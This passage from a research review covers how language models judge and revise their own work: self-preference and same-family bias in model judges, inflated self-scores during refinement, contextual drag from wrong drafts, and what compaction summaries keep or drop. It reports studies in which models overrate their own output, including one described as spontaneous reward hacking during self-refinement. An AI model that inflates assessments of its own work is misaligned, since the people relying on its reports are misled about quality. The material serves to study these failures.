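| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

The last row is directly relevant to the 2024 news experiment. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about half the time, but other models' inferior summaries about two thirds of the time. GPT-3.5 also chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models'. These results call for some caution because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and the GPT-4 figure is based on 59 of them.

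The 89.6% also makes self-preference look less important than it should. The original figure counts every vote for a worse answer as self-preference, but random guessing would pick the worse answer half the time, so any control for guessing would remove much of that figure. The remaining excess is near zero for many small models, but on MMLU it is 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B. Large models get fewer questions wrong, so these two results come from only 50 and 58 questions, but both are statistically significant.

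The control depends on the two wrong answers being equally bad, but one can be worse than the other even when both are worse than the reference. When Roytburg and colleagues used only cases in which both models had given the same wrong answer, the results were similar but noisier. They also asked the judges to reason step by step before voting, a remedy recommended in earlier work. This reduced the excess for some judges but increased it for several Qwen models.

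### Newer models ranking medical answers

Much newer models show a large preference in a different kind of test. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used an existing set of 620 questions that practising doctors had asked at work. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then received the eight answers in random order, without names, and ranked them from best to worst.

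Here the answer stays the same and only the judge changes. For each answer, the measure is:

```
rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author
```

A positive value means that the author ranked the answer higher than the others did. The average was 1.22 positions, and all eight judges had a positive value.

| Judge | Rank bias | Own answer ranked above a competitor | Own score minus others' score (0–5 scale) |
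|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

The three measures can disagree about the same judge. Terra scored all answers harshly, so it gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but still ranked them above nearly all competing answers. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers below its competitors', so on wins alone it would appear not to favour them, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

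Rank bias is also limited by how highly the other judges already rank a model's answers, which affects comparisons between models. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias could not have been much above 1, and it was 0.97. GPT-5.6 Sol could have a larger bias because the other judges placed its answers at about 4.7 on average. Its win rate implies that it placed them at about 1.7.

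Guesswork might again explain the two Qwen results. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers at 4.5 on average. The other judges put Qwen's answers near the bottom, so a Qwen model that guessed would rank its own answers higher than the other judges did. Guesswork can't explain the results for Sol, for which random ranking would give a bias of about 0.2, or Terra, for which it would give a negative bias.

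Ansari and colleagues then changed the conditions to look for a cause. Without a list of criteria, the bias was 1.26. When every answer carried the name of the model that wrote it, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. Hiding names, the obvious safeguard against self-preference, therefore did not help here. The judges were apparently responding to something in the answers themselves, such as their style, formatting or way of reasoning.

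Doctors have not yet checked the results, so it is partly unclear what the bias means. A judge that disagrees with seven others may still be right. A model that treats detailed references as a sign of quality will write answers that include them and rank such answers highly, whoever wrote them. The measure counts this as self-preference even though authorship plays no part in it.

### When the judge is told whose text it is

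Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the experiment. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a setting. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. No model wrote a story, so wording, length and formatting could not reveal which model had made a selection.

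In the blind round, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for how strict each judge was and how good each selection was. The remaining advantage for a judge's own work was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, two judges that gave nearly everything the same one or two scores.

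The second round paired selections that a judge had scored about equally. The judge was told that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Selections labelled "self" scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled "other", and the true author made no difference. Six judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second. A repeat with full research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style, found a smaller effect of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In this repeat, "self" labels raised the scores for novelty but lowered those for feasibility.

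One blind experiment found a strong preference and another found none, probably mainly because the material differed. Medical answers are several paragraphs of prose that show the writing habits of the model that produced them, while a selection of story ingredients shows almost none. Each model did make typical choices, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance, but these differences may have been too small to affect the judges. Both results make sense if blind self-preference is mostly a preference for a certain writing style.

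The findings on labels are harder to reconcile. Telling a judge that a text was its own raised the score in one study, while showing model names slightly reduced the bias in the other. However, the two labels give the judge different information. "Your own selection" explicitly identifies the text as the judge's own, whereas a judge shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" can use it in its own favour only if it connects that name with itself. A name also carries whatever reputation the model has.

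The "self" label matters for self-refinement because the draft usually appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. A scaffold could avoid the label by presenting the draft as anonymous text, but the style would stay the same, and Chae and colleagues note that nobody has yet established whether withholding authorship works reliably. Calling the draft another model's work may overcorrect, since most of the judges gave lower scores to text labelled that way.

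### Against human work

A model's preference for its own text would matter most when someone else has written a better version. In the 2024 news experiment, the models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person, but they may prefer machine-written text in general. Comparing a model's summaries with human ones can't distinguish between these two biases, and either could lead a model to reject a better human version.

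The follow-up in November covered six models, including two of the strongest available. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This agrees with the 2024 news experiment, in which models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. In both cases, the models may prefer machine-written text in general, rather than their own in particular. Comparing a model's output with a person's can't separate the two preferences, but either would lead a model to reject a person's better version.

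### Judges from the same family

If a model prefers its own text because of the way it is written, a closely related model may share that preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four older families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judge models compared pairs of answers to 194 requests, with each pair shown in both orders, and no judge saw its own answers.

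Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by holding the answers fixed and comparing judges. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, and the judges from the other three families gave the same answers 54.4%, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's lift was also 7.6 points, Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's was 3.4. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers mostly measures how good the family's answers are. In these data, that figure correlated at 0.95 with the families' general ability, and it made Qwen, the strongest, look very biased and Yi, the weakest, look fair.

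The lift remained after the researchers adjusted for human opinions of the answers, although their two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items. It may be an underestimate, because swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons and the researchers counted these as ties.

Familiarity may explain much of the effect. The researchers measured the probability each judge assigned to the tokens of each answer. On average, it was about twice as high for answers from the judge's own model family as for other answers. Controlling for this probability reduced the family effect by 61% on the scale of their statistical model. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because whatever makes the text predictable to the judge might also make it seem better.

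The medical rankings similarly suggest that current models favour answers from the same developer's other models nearly as much as their own. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But if models were neutral towards the other answer from their family, the average should be roughly half their bias towards their own answer. Instead, the two figures are almost the same.

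In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found a smaller family effect. Garg trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. The judges favoured stories from their own family or character only slightly.

A smaller model from the same family is a convenient choice for a developer who wants a second model to review drafts. It wouldn't have written the draft or seen the conversation that led to it, but it may still share many preferences with the model that wrote it. An unrelated model guards better against this bias, although it may make some of the same factual mistakes. The choice of judge also affected results in the four-family experiment, where 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel when the panel included a judge related to one of the candidates.

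### What happens to the score during refinement

In self-refinement, a model usually has no one else's text to compare with its own. It scores its draft, revises it and scores it again, so the scores need to be accurate. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) followed this process for up to ten rounds in six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. These models, which are also old, translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Some also solved maths problems and wrote texts that had to include about 30 given concepts.

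Xu and colleagues use two statistics. Let x be the model's score for a text minus the text's true score:

```
Bias  = (1/n) Σ x_i
dSkew = 1 − Σ |x_i − x_j| / Σ |x_i + x_j|
```

Bias is the average overestimate. Distance skewness, or dSkew, sums over all pairs of texts to measure how lopsided the errors are around zero. It is 0 if overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 if the model is wrong by the same amount in the same direction every time. Bias can be zero even when the errors are lopsided. For example, if a model overrates three drafts by 1 point each and underrates a fourth by 3 points, its bias is zero, but its dSkew is 1 − 24/36 = 0.33 because it overrates most of its drafts.

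Translations received scores from −25 to 0, losing 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. The true scores mostly came from BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. For Yoruba, a human rater also scored 50 translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth. GPT-4's bias, measured against that rater's scores, rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6. GPT-4's skewness rose from 0.45 to 0.69. The translations had not measurably improved.

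For example, GPT-4's first translation of a sentence about diabetic mice changed the mice to rats and got their medical history backwards. The human rater and GPT-4 both gave it −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "at this point" to "currently" and later "presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and "he elaborated". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation 0, a perfect score.

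The changes did make the text read better, as an automatic measure of fluency and understandability rose steadily for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. In a related test, the three models paraphrased translations by an unrelated system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. The paraphrases were worse, but all three models overrated them more, or underrated them less, than the originals.

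Part of the growing bias probably comes from the procedure, because the scaffold kept a revision only if the model's own score for it had gone up. Even an unbiased judge makes random errors, and this rule keeps the revisions that the judge happens to overrate. The same applies when a model picks the best of many samples by its own score. LLaMA2-7B's bias grew from 8.8 to 20.9 as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32. A scaffold that keeps the version of each section with the highest self-assigned score would therefore accumulate overrated text over a long task.

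Accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. Xu and colleagues guided GPT-4's refinement with InstructScore, a separate model that compares a translation with a correct reference translation and reports the location, type and severity of each error, without giving the correction. Human raters' score for GPT-4's translation of the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. GPT-4 evidently knew enough to fix the translation, but had not found the errors by itself.

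Larger models also did better in this test. The bias of LLaMA2-70B levelled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the 7B and 13B models kept growing. But size does not seem to reduce a model's preference for its own text. In the experiment by Roytburg and colleagues, larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference after the control for guessing. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. A strong model may be better at finding errors and still favour its own way of writing when neither text has an obvious error.

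The context can also inflate scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds. One copy of the model judged the essay and suggested changes, and another copy made them. Every revision went on to the next round whatever its score, so selection can't explain the result. Human annotators scored each version by the same criteria, without seeing earlier versions.

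The scores GPT-3.5 gave its own essays rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, while the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or declined. GPT-4 also overrated its own essays, but their human scores rose in the later rounds, so the gap was less serious.

Pan and colleagues then had the same model score the finished essays in a fresh context, without the earlier drafts and feedback. For GPT-3.5, these scores stayed close to the human scores. The fresh judge had the same parameters as the judge in the loop and was also reading the same model's writing, so neither factor was enough to inflate the scores.

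The amount of history mattered less than whether the judge and the author shared it. When both were given the same number of earlier rounds, GPT-3.5's scores diverged from the human scores, and diverged more with three rounds than with one. When one was given three rounds and the other was given one, the difference from the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to score a draft in a separate session, even when the same model does the scoring.

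## How earlier mistakes pull later drafts, and whether a summary removes them

In the essay experiment, the model's scores were more accurate when its context no longer held the earlier drafts and feedback. A failed attempt left in the context can also make the next attempt go wrong in a similar way, which is called contextual drag. It could also be useful, because it shows one approach that doesn't work. Compaction replaces the old text with a summary, so it might remove the drag, unless the summary repeats the mistake.

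### Solving a problem with a wrong draft in view

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 11 reasoning models on eight tasks. Four were sets of competition maths problems from AIME and the Harvard–MIT tournament HMMT. The others were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux), a test of reasoning about code and an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24. The paper tested GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the maths problems because of the cost.

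For each task, the three best open-weight models supplied the drafts. Cheng and colleagues kept only the problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers, which left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Every model answered each problem 16 times under each of three conditions: with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two wrong drafts. The researchers prompted the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas. In a further test of six open-weight models, they included a draft in the prompt but no instruction to check it. The table shows percentage accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems.

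| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One wrong draft, no instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 66.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 41.3 |

After one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell by 34 points and GPT-5's by less than one. GPT-5 did lose about six points on AIME 2025, but that subset has only 13 problems. Most of the open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points in mathematics and often more elsewhere. For example, Nemotron-32B fell from 67.3% to 32.7% on MMLU-Redux.

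About two thirds of GPT-OSS-20B's fall, the most dramatic in the table, came from the instruction to check the draft rather than from the draft alone. Without that instruction, the model scored 41.3%, as the last column shows. Checking makes the response longer, which may itself lower accuracy. The instruction made little difference to Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B on these problems. On GPQA it helped Nemotron-32B, which scored 49.4% with it and 39.4% without it, but both scores were far below the 66.8% the model reached with no draft.

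Wrong drafts sometimes helped the weakest models. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went from 5.1% to 9.8% on HMMT 2024 when given two wrong drafts. Much stronger models had written those drafts, and even a failed solution can contain useful steps.

### How the new answer resembles the old one

Any distracting text might lower accuracy, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model is repeating the draft's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to look for a closer resemblance between the model's new mistakes and those in the draft. In this game, the player must combine four whole numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once.

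Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches meet. The edit distance between two trees is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, where a change adds, removes or relabels one point on the tree. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the draft is:

```
(6 × 4) + (3 − 2) = 25     wrong draft
(6 × 4) × (3 − 2) = 24     1 change from the draft
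(6 × 3) + (4 + 2) = 24     3 changes from the draft
```

The last two lines are both correct, but the first of the two keeps most of the draft's structure. Without the draft, nothing would make a model more likely to write that line than the other.

When the context contained a wrong draft, the models' answers were consistently closer to that draft than the answers they wrote without one. The gap remained when Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to reuse sound ideas, so that instruction alone doesn't explain it. Staying close to a draft can be the best choice when it needs only a small repair, but it becomes a problem when the whole approach is wrong and the model keeps adjusting details.

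### Knowing that the draft is wrong

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not fully restore their accuracy, which suggests that they were not failing only because they believed it. Cheng and colleagues told the models several times in the prompt that the draft was incorrect and warned them not to copy its final answer. GPT-OSS-20B again scored 17.5% on the AIME 2024 problems. GPT-OSS-120B scored 25.0%, down from 43.8% without the warning. Nemotron-32B improved from 67.5% to 76.9%, but did not get back to 83.8%.

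MMLU-Redux was the exception, as five of the six models scored higher with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. Its questions are multiple-choice, so the label rules out one of the options.

Some models also recognised the error unaided. In the answers where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, Cheng and colleagues found that Nemotron-32B scored 93.3%, higher than with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5%, against 51.9% with no draft. Selecting these answers favours the runs in which the model understood the problem best, so it may exaggerate Nemotron's recovery. It should also have raised GPT-OSS-20B's score, yet that model still usually failed to solve the problem after rejecting the draft.

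### Cleaning up the draft

Cheng and colleagues also tried two ways of changing the draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revised the draft, then solved the problem seeing only the revised version. In the second, it wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, extracted the steps from the draft that were correct and fitted the strategy, and then solved the problem seeing only those steps.

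On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B scored 52.5% with a revised draft and 53.1% with a filtered one, both about level with its score without a draft. The fair comparison is with 41.3%, because neither method's final prompt included the instruction to check. Results on GPQA were more uneven. Qwen3-32B scored 22.7% with the original draft, 27.0% with a revised draft and 58.4% with a filtered one, compared with 57.6% with no draft.

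Filtering was generally more reliable, probably because the strategy came from a context without the mistake. A model revising a bad draft still has that draft in its context, so its mistakes can affect the revision too. However, both methods depend on how well the model identifies correct steps, and both at least double the computation required.

The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error. They built 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. The examples with correct drafts reused the draft's answer, while the others continued with a solution that the model had written without seeing any draft. Accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three maths tests.

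The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts. When given one, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.1% before training to 50.6% after. If half the drafts in a refinement loop were correct, average accuracy would stay at about 45% on AIME 2024 and fall from 46% to 35% on AIME 2025. Training that looks successful when tested only on wrong drafts could therefore make the whole loop less accurate.

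### The model's own mistakes

Most of these results concern mistakes that another model made. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-OSS-20B supplied any of the AIME 2024 drafts, so their figures in the table show how they handled other models' drafts. The open-weight models that did supply drafts may sometimes have received their own drafts.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B worked only from its own drafts, some right and some wrong. It solved each problem, read its solution, wrote another and repeated the process. Its accuracy declined gradually over the rounds, while a vote over independent fresh attempts became steadily more accurate. The earlier figures would predict this decline. On AIME 2024, the model repaired 17.5% of wrong drafts and spoiled 26.9% of correct ones. At those rates, the repair-and-spoil formula gives an accuracy limit of 39%, below the 51.9% the model reached from a fresh start.

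Would a model deal with a mistake better if somebody else had made it? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In a simple case, the question was 1 + 1 and the wrong answer was 3. When the user had written the 3, the model pointed out the mistake. When the 3 was in its own reply, the model ended the reply there. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

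```
blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in model's reply) / P(right answer | error in user's message)
```

A blind spot of 0 means that the model recovers equally well whether the error is in the user's message or in its own reply, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own reply. On the simplest questions, one 8-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% when it was in its own reply, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.462/0.906 = 0.49. The average over 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 0.645, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.414.

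The errors were identical, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because the typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no such words, while reasoning models, which had a small blind spot or none, learn from text full of them. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such text reduced its blind spot by 76%.

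The model continues an answer after its own error but begins a new one after a user's error, and Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate this difference from the effect of apparent authorship. Self-refinement asks for a review in a new turn, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how often a model would overlook errors in that setting. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a draft into the user's message is easy, but this evidence suggests it would expose only a small share of the real errors.

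Contextual drag is separate from the blind spot, because a model can notice an error and still follow the approach that led to it. Cheng and colleagues used reasoning models and put the drafts in the prompt. Tsui found little or no blind spot under these conditions, but Cheng and colleagues still saw accuracy fall.

### Mistakes in a long record

Errors can also affect later steps in an agent's record, which contains many small steps rather than one finished draft. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) set the share of errors in a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, beyond the effect of length alone. Larger models did no better. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that on simple lookups and additions, this effect disappears when the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning did not remove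 contextual drag on hard maths problems, perhaps because a plausible but mistaken proof is harder to redo correctly than a running sum.

In ordinary conversations, a crude remedy is to leave the model's earlier replies out of the context and keep only the user's messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that this often leaves the quality of the next reply about the same, partly because 36.4% of the user turns in its sample of real conversations were largely self-contained. Keeping the old replies can do harm. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), if the model misreads a request early on, its misreading stays in the context and can outweigh the user's later clarifications.

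But old replies also contain results the model needs. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that keeping old replies helps in some cases and interferes in others, depending on the model and the task, and it recommends removing them selectively. An agent that lost all its earlier work would have to start the task again, so a summary is meant to keep the useful part.

### What happens to the mistake in a summary

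A summary can leave out a failed approach, but it can also keep the approach's conclusion and drop the reasoning that would reveal the fault. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of compaction, counts it as an error when a summary presents an open hypothesis as settled, but does not count it as a distortion when a summary accurately repeats an agent's unverified belief, even if the belief is false. A summary can therefore be faithful by this standard and still pass on a mistake. The agent's next steps often depend on what the summary says. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry in 29 of 35 failed runs.

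*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a summary of a failed attempt with the transcript it was written from. GPT-5.4 mini tried to fix 75 real bugs in Python programs, six times each, and failed 181 times. For each failure, the model tried again from the original code under several conditions. In one it knew nothing of the first attempt, in another it received a shortened transcript, and in a third it received a lesson that the same model had written from that transcript. The lesson listed the suspected files and functions, the root cause, what had failed and what to do next.

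A plain retry fixed 29.8% of the failures. Every kind of memory did better, by 5.5 to 9.9 points, but no gain was statistically significant. The lesson did 1.7 points worse than the transcript (95% interval from 8.7 points worse to 4.9 better) and required an extra call to the model. With the larger GPT-5.4, the lesson did 3.5 points worse. Summarising the failure as a lesson therefore had no visible advantage over showing the transcript, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

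The failed attempts also did no visible harm here, unlike the wrong drafts in mathematics. This is probably because the transcripts included test output and file contents, which the agent would otherwise have used some of its eight steps to find again. A wrong maths solution contains no comparable information. The gains shrank when Ye and colleagues ran each program's full set of tests, because agents that had seen the earlier test results more often broke something else.

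Some mistakes recur whatever the context contains. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongPuzzleBench*, had agents play puzzle games in which a legal move can make the level unsolvable several moves before anyone would notice. When told that the level was unsolvable, the agents restarted, but most of them made it unsolvable again, with or without a memory of the failed attempt. They chose moves that made visible progress and overlooked the options those moves used up. A summary can't remove this kind of error, because the error comes from how the model chooses moves, not from the context.

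### Choosing when to summarise

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how a model's answers changed across repeated summaries. Qwen3-4B worked on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level maths problems, and summarised its work about every 16,000 tokens. It then continued from the problem and a summary of at most 512 tokens. After a summary, the answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times.

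After summarising, the model therefore corrected more answers than it made wrong, but 40% of these changes were still for the worse. The counts don't isolate the effect of the summaries, because the model also did another round of work after each one, and some answers would have changed anyway.

Li and colleagues suspected that many losses came from summarising at the wrong time. In one example, an agent had to identify a mushroom from several clues. A summary in the middle of the search removed already verified facts, and the agent then guessed "Morel Mushroom" instead of "Medusa mushroom". Their scaffold, SelfCompact, regularly prompts the model to check whether it is a good time to summarise, using a short rubric of yes/no conditions. The model must support each yes with evidence from its work.

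In mathematics, the rubric allows a summary only when the model has produced a final answer, or when its last two rounds have added nothing new and it can give a specific next step. The table compares this policy with the others on IMO-AnswerBench.

| Policy | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 38.9 | 16,000 |
| Summary at fixed intervals | 41.4 | 44,000 |
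| Model chooses the moment, no rubric | 40.9 | not reported |
| Model chooses the moment by the rubric | 45.5 | 48,000 |
| Ideal policy: skip the summary if the answer is right | 52.9 | 44,000 |

With the rubric, the model scored 4.1 points higher than with fixed intervals, while using slightly more tokens. Without the rubric, the advantage disappeared, so letting the model control the timing was not enough. The rubric also scored higher than fixed intervals in 11 of 12 combinations of model and maths test.

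The runs in the first row used about a third of the tokens, so the improvement over them may come from more work on each problem rather than from the summaries. A fairer test would use the extra tokens for independent attempts and take a vote. The ideal policy can't be used in practice because it needs to know which answers are right. Like the answer key in the early self-correction experiments, it prevents the loss of correct answers, and comparing its 52.9% with the other scores shows how much those losses reduce accuracy.

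SelfCompact's instructions do little to remove mistakes. The model is told to remove false starts but keep any final answer it has found, so a wrong answer can survive after its working is deleted. The next prompt includes a warning that the earlier attempt may be wrong, but Cheng and colleagues found that a much stronger warning did not remove contextual drag. The gain probably comes more from keeping good results than from removing bad ones.

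For agents that search the web, the rubric treats a lack of progress in the opposite way, blocking a summary when recent searches have found nothing new. It also blocks one when the record is valuable for its many small findings, such as a list of failed queries that keeps the agent from repeating them. Averaged over three search tests, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 36.6% without compaction, 41.5% with summaries at a fixed threshold, 41.0% when it chose when to summarise without a rubric, and 46.4% when it chose with one.

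Li and colleagues also tried deleting the agent's entire history at the fixed threshold, without a summary. This beat keeping everything by 1.6 points for GLM-4.7-Flash and by about 3 points for each of two larger models. Old text may have been misleading the agents, but deletion also gave them room to continue, whereas the runs without compaction stopped when the context window was full. Fixed-interval summaries did better than deletion on average for all three models, so the agents needed some of what they had found.

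## What a self-written summary keeps, drops and adds

The summaries that helped the search agents still left out most of the record. The model selects what to keep while writing one short text, usually in the middle of a task and with nobody checking it.

### One compaction, step by step

Salle and colleagues ran all their experiments in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold for coding agents that follows a typical summarisation procedure. After each of the model's turns, OpenCode compares the number of tokens in use with a limit, which the researchers set between 160,000 and 380,000. When the count reaches the limit, OpenCode prompts the model to write a summary that includes the work done and in progress, the files being changed, the next steps, important technical decisions, and "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

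The model writes the summary, and the scaffold then starts a new context containing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. With the limit at 160,000 tokens, this happened about 5 times per run for Claude Opus 4.6, about 15 times for GPT-5.4 and about 28 times for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Writing for questions nobody has asked yet

When the model writes its summary, it usually knows its next step but not the ones after that. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading test with several questions per paragraph. Each compaction method could use one of a paragraph's questions while shortening it, and the others stayed hidden until afterwards.

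One paragraph has seven sentences about the poet Pushkin. The known question is whether he was a published and recognised author, which the first two sentences answer. The hidden question is what was happening to him in 1820, when the government had him transferred from the capital, which the sixth sentence answers. With room for two sentences, GPT-6 Luna kept the first two, and then gave the correct answer to the hidden question a probability of zero. When random deletion happened to keep the sixth sentence, the same model gave that answer a probability of one.

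The table gives average accuracy when about a quarter of the tokens remained. Qwen3.8-Flash wrote the summaries, and GPT-6 Luna answered the questions. With the full paragraph, accuracy was about 89% on both kinds of question, and rejecting every proposed answer would score 55.6%.

| Text that remained | Known question (%) | Hidden questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 67.3 | 68.3 |
| Sentences selected for the known question | 78.7 | 67.9 |
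| Summary written for the known question | 88.5 | 65.4 |
| Summary written for unknown later questions | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| Words selected by LLMLingua-2, without any question | 80.9 | 80.7 |

The summary written for the known question was almost as useful as the full paragraph for answering that question, but less useful than random sentences for answering the hidden questions. GPT-6.1 Sol's summaries showed a similar trade-off, although the ones written for the known question did about as well as random sentences on the hidden questions. LLMLingua-2, a 2024 program that deletes individual words, did best on the hidden questions. It mostly removes words such as "the" and "of", so more names and facts fit into the same space.

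An agent's later steps can be easier to predict. Yao and colleagues also used recorded customer-service sessions in which the agent had to pass the correct order or product number to its tools. Keeping the parts needed for the next tool call preserved the correct number for 66.4% of later calls, compared with 42.4% for random deletion, and raised accuracy on those calls by 22 points. LLMLingua-2 showed no clear gain, since it can keep only part of an order number, which the tool can't use.

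In a further test on 120 of these records, the selection also used a model's predictions of ten questions that might come up later. Accuracy on the later calls rose by another 12.8 points, but accuracy on the next call fell by 10.6 because space was limited and preparing for later questions left less room for what the next call needed.

### Progress in files and progress in the context

Some of what a summary leaves out still exists elsewhere. *CompAct-Bench* had twelve recent models write summaries a tenth as long as the original record, and a separate agent continued from them. That agent had already solved every task in three out of three attempts, but working from the summaries it succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average. It could take only as many further actions as the original successful run had used, so some runs may have failed only because they needed more.

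Later compaction lowered success in search but raised it in coding. The search agent succeeded 52.9% of the time when compaction came a quarter of the way through the task, and 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In coding, the same delay raised success from 64.0% to 86.1%. A search agent's findings exist mostly in its context, while a coding agent has already saved much of its progress in the program's files.

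The researchers also had the coding agent continue from the files without a summary. At the quarter mark, it succeeded 66.7% of the time, slightly more often than with a summary. At the three-quarter mark, its success rate was 71.9%, 14 points lower than with a summary. Late in a task, the summary could supply information missing from the files, such as rejected approaches and unfinished steps.

When a summary left out completed work, the agent often repeated that work until it ran out of actions. The agent was more likely to stop too early when a summary presented tentative evidence as settled.

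### Rules lost at each compaction

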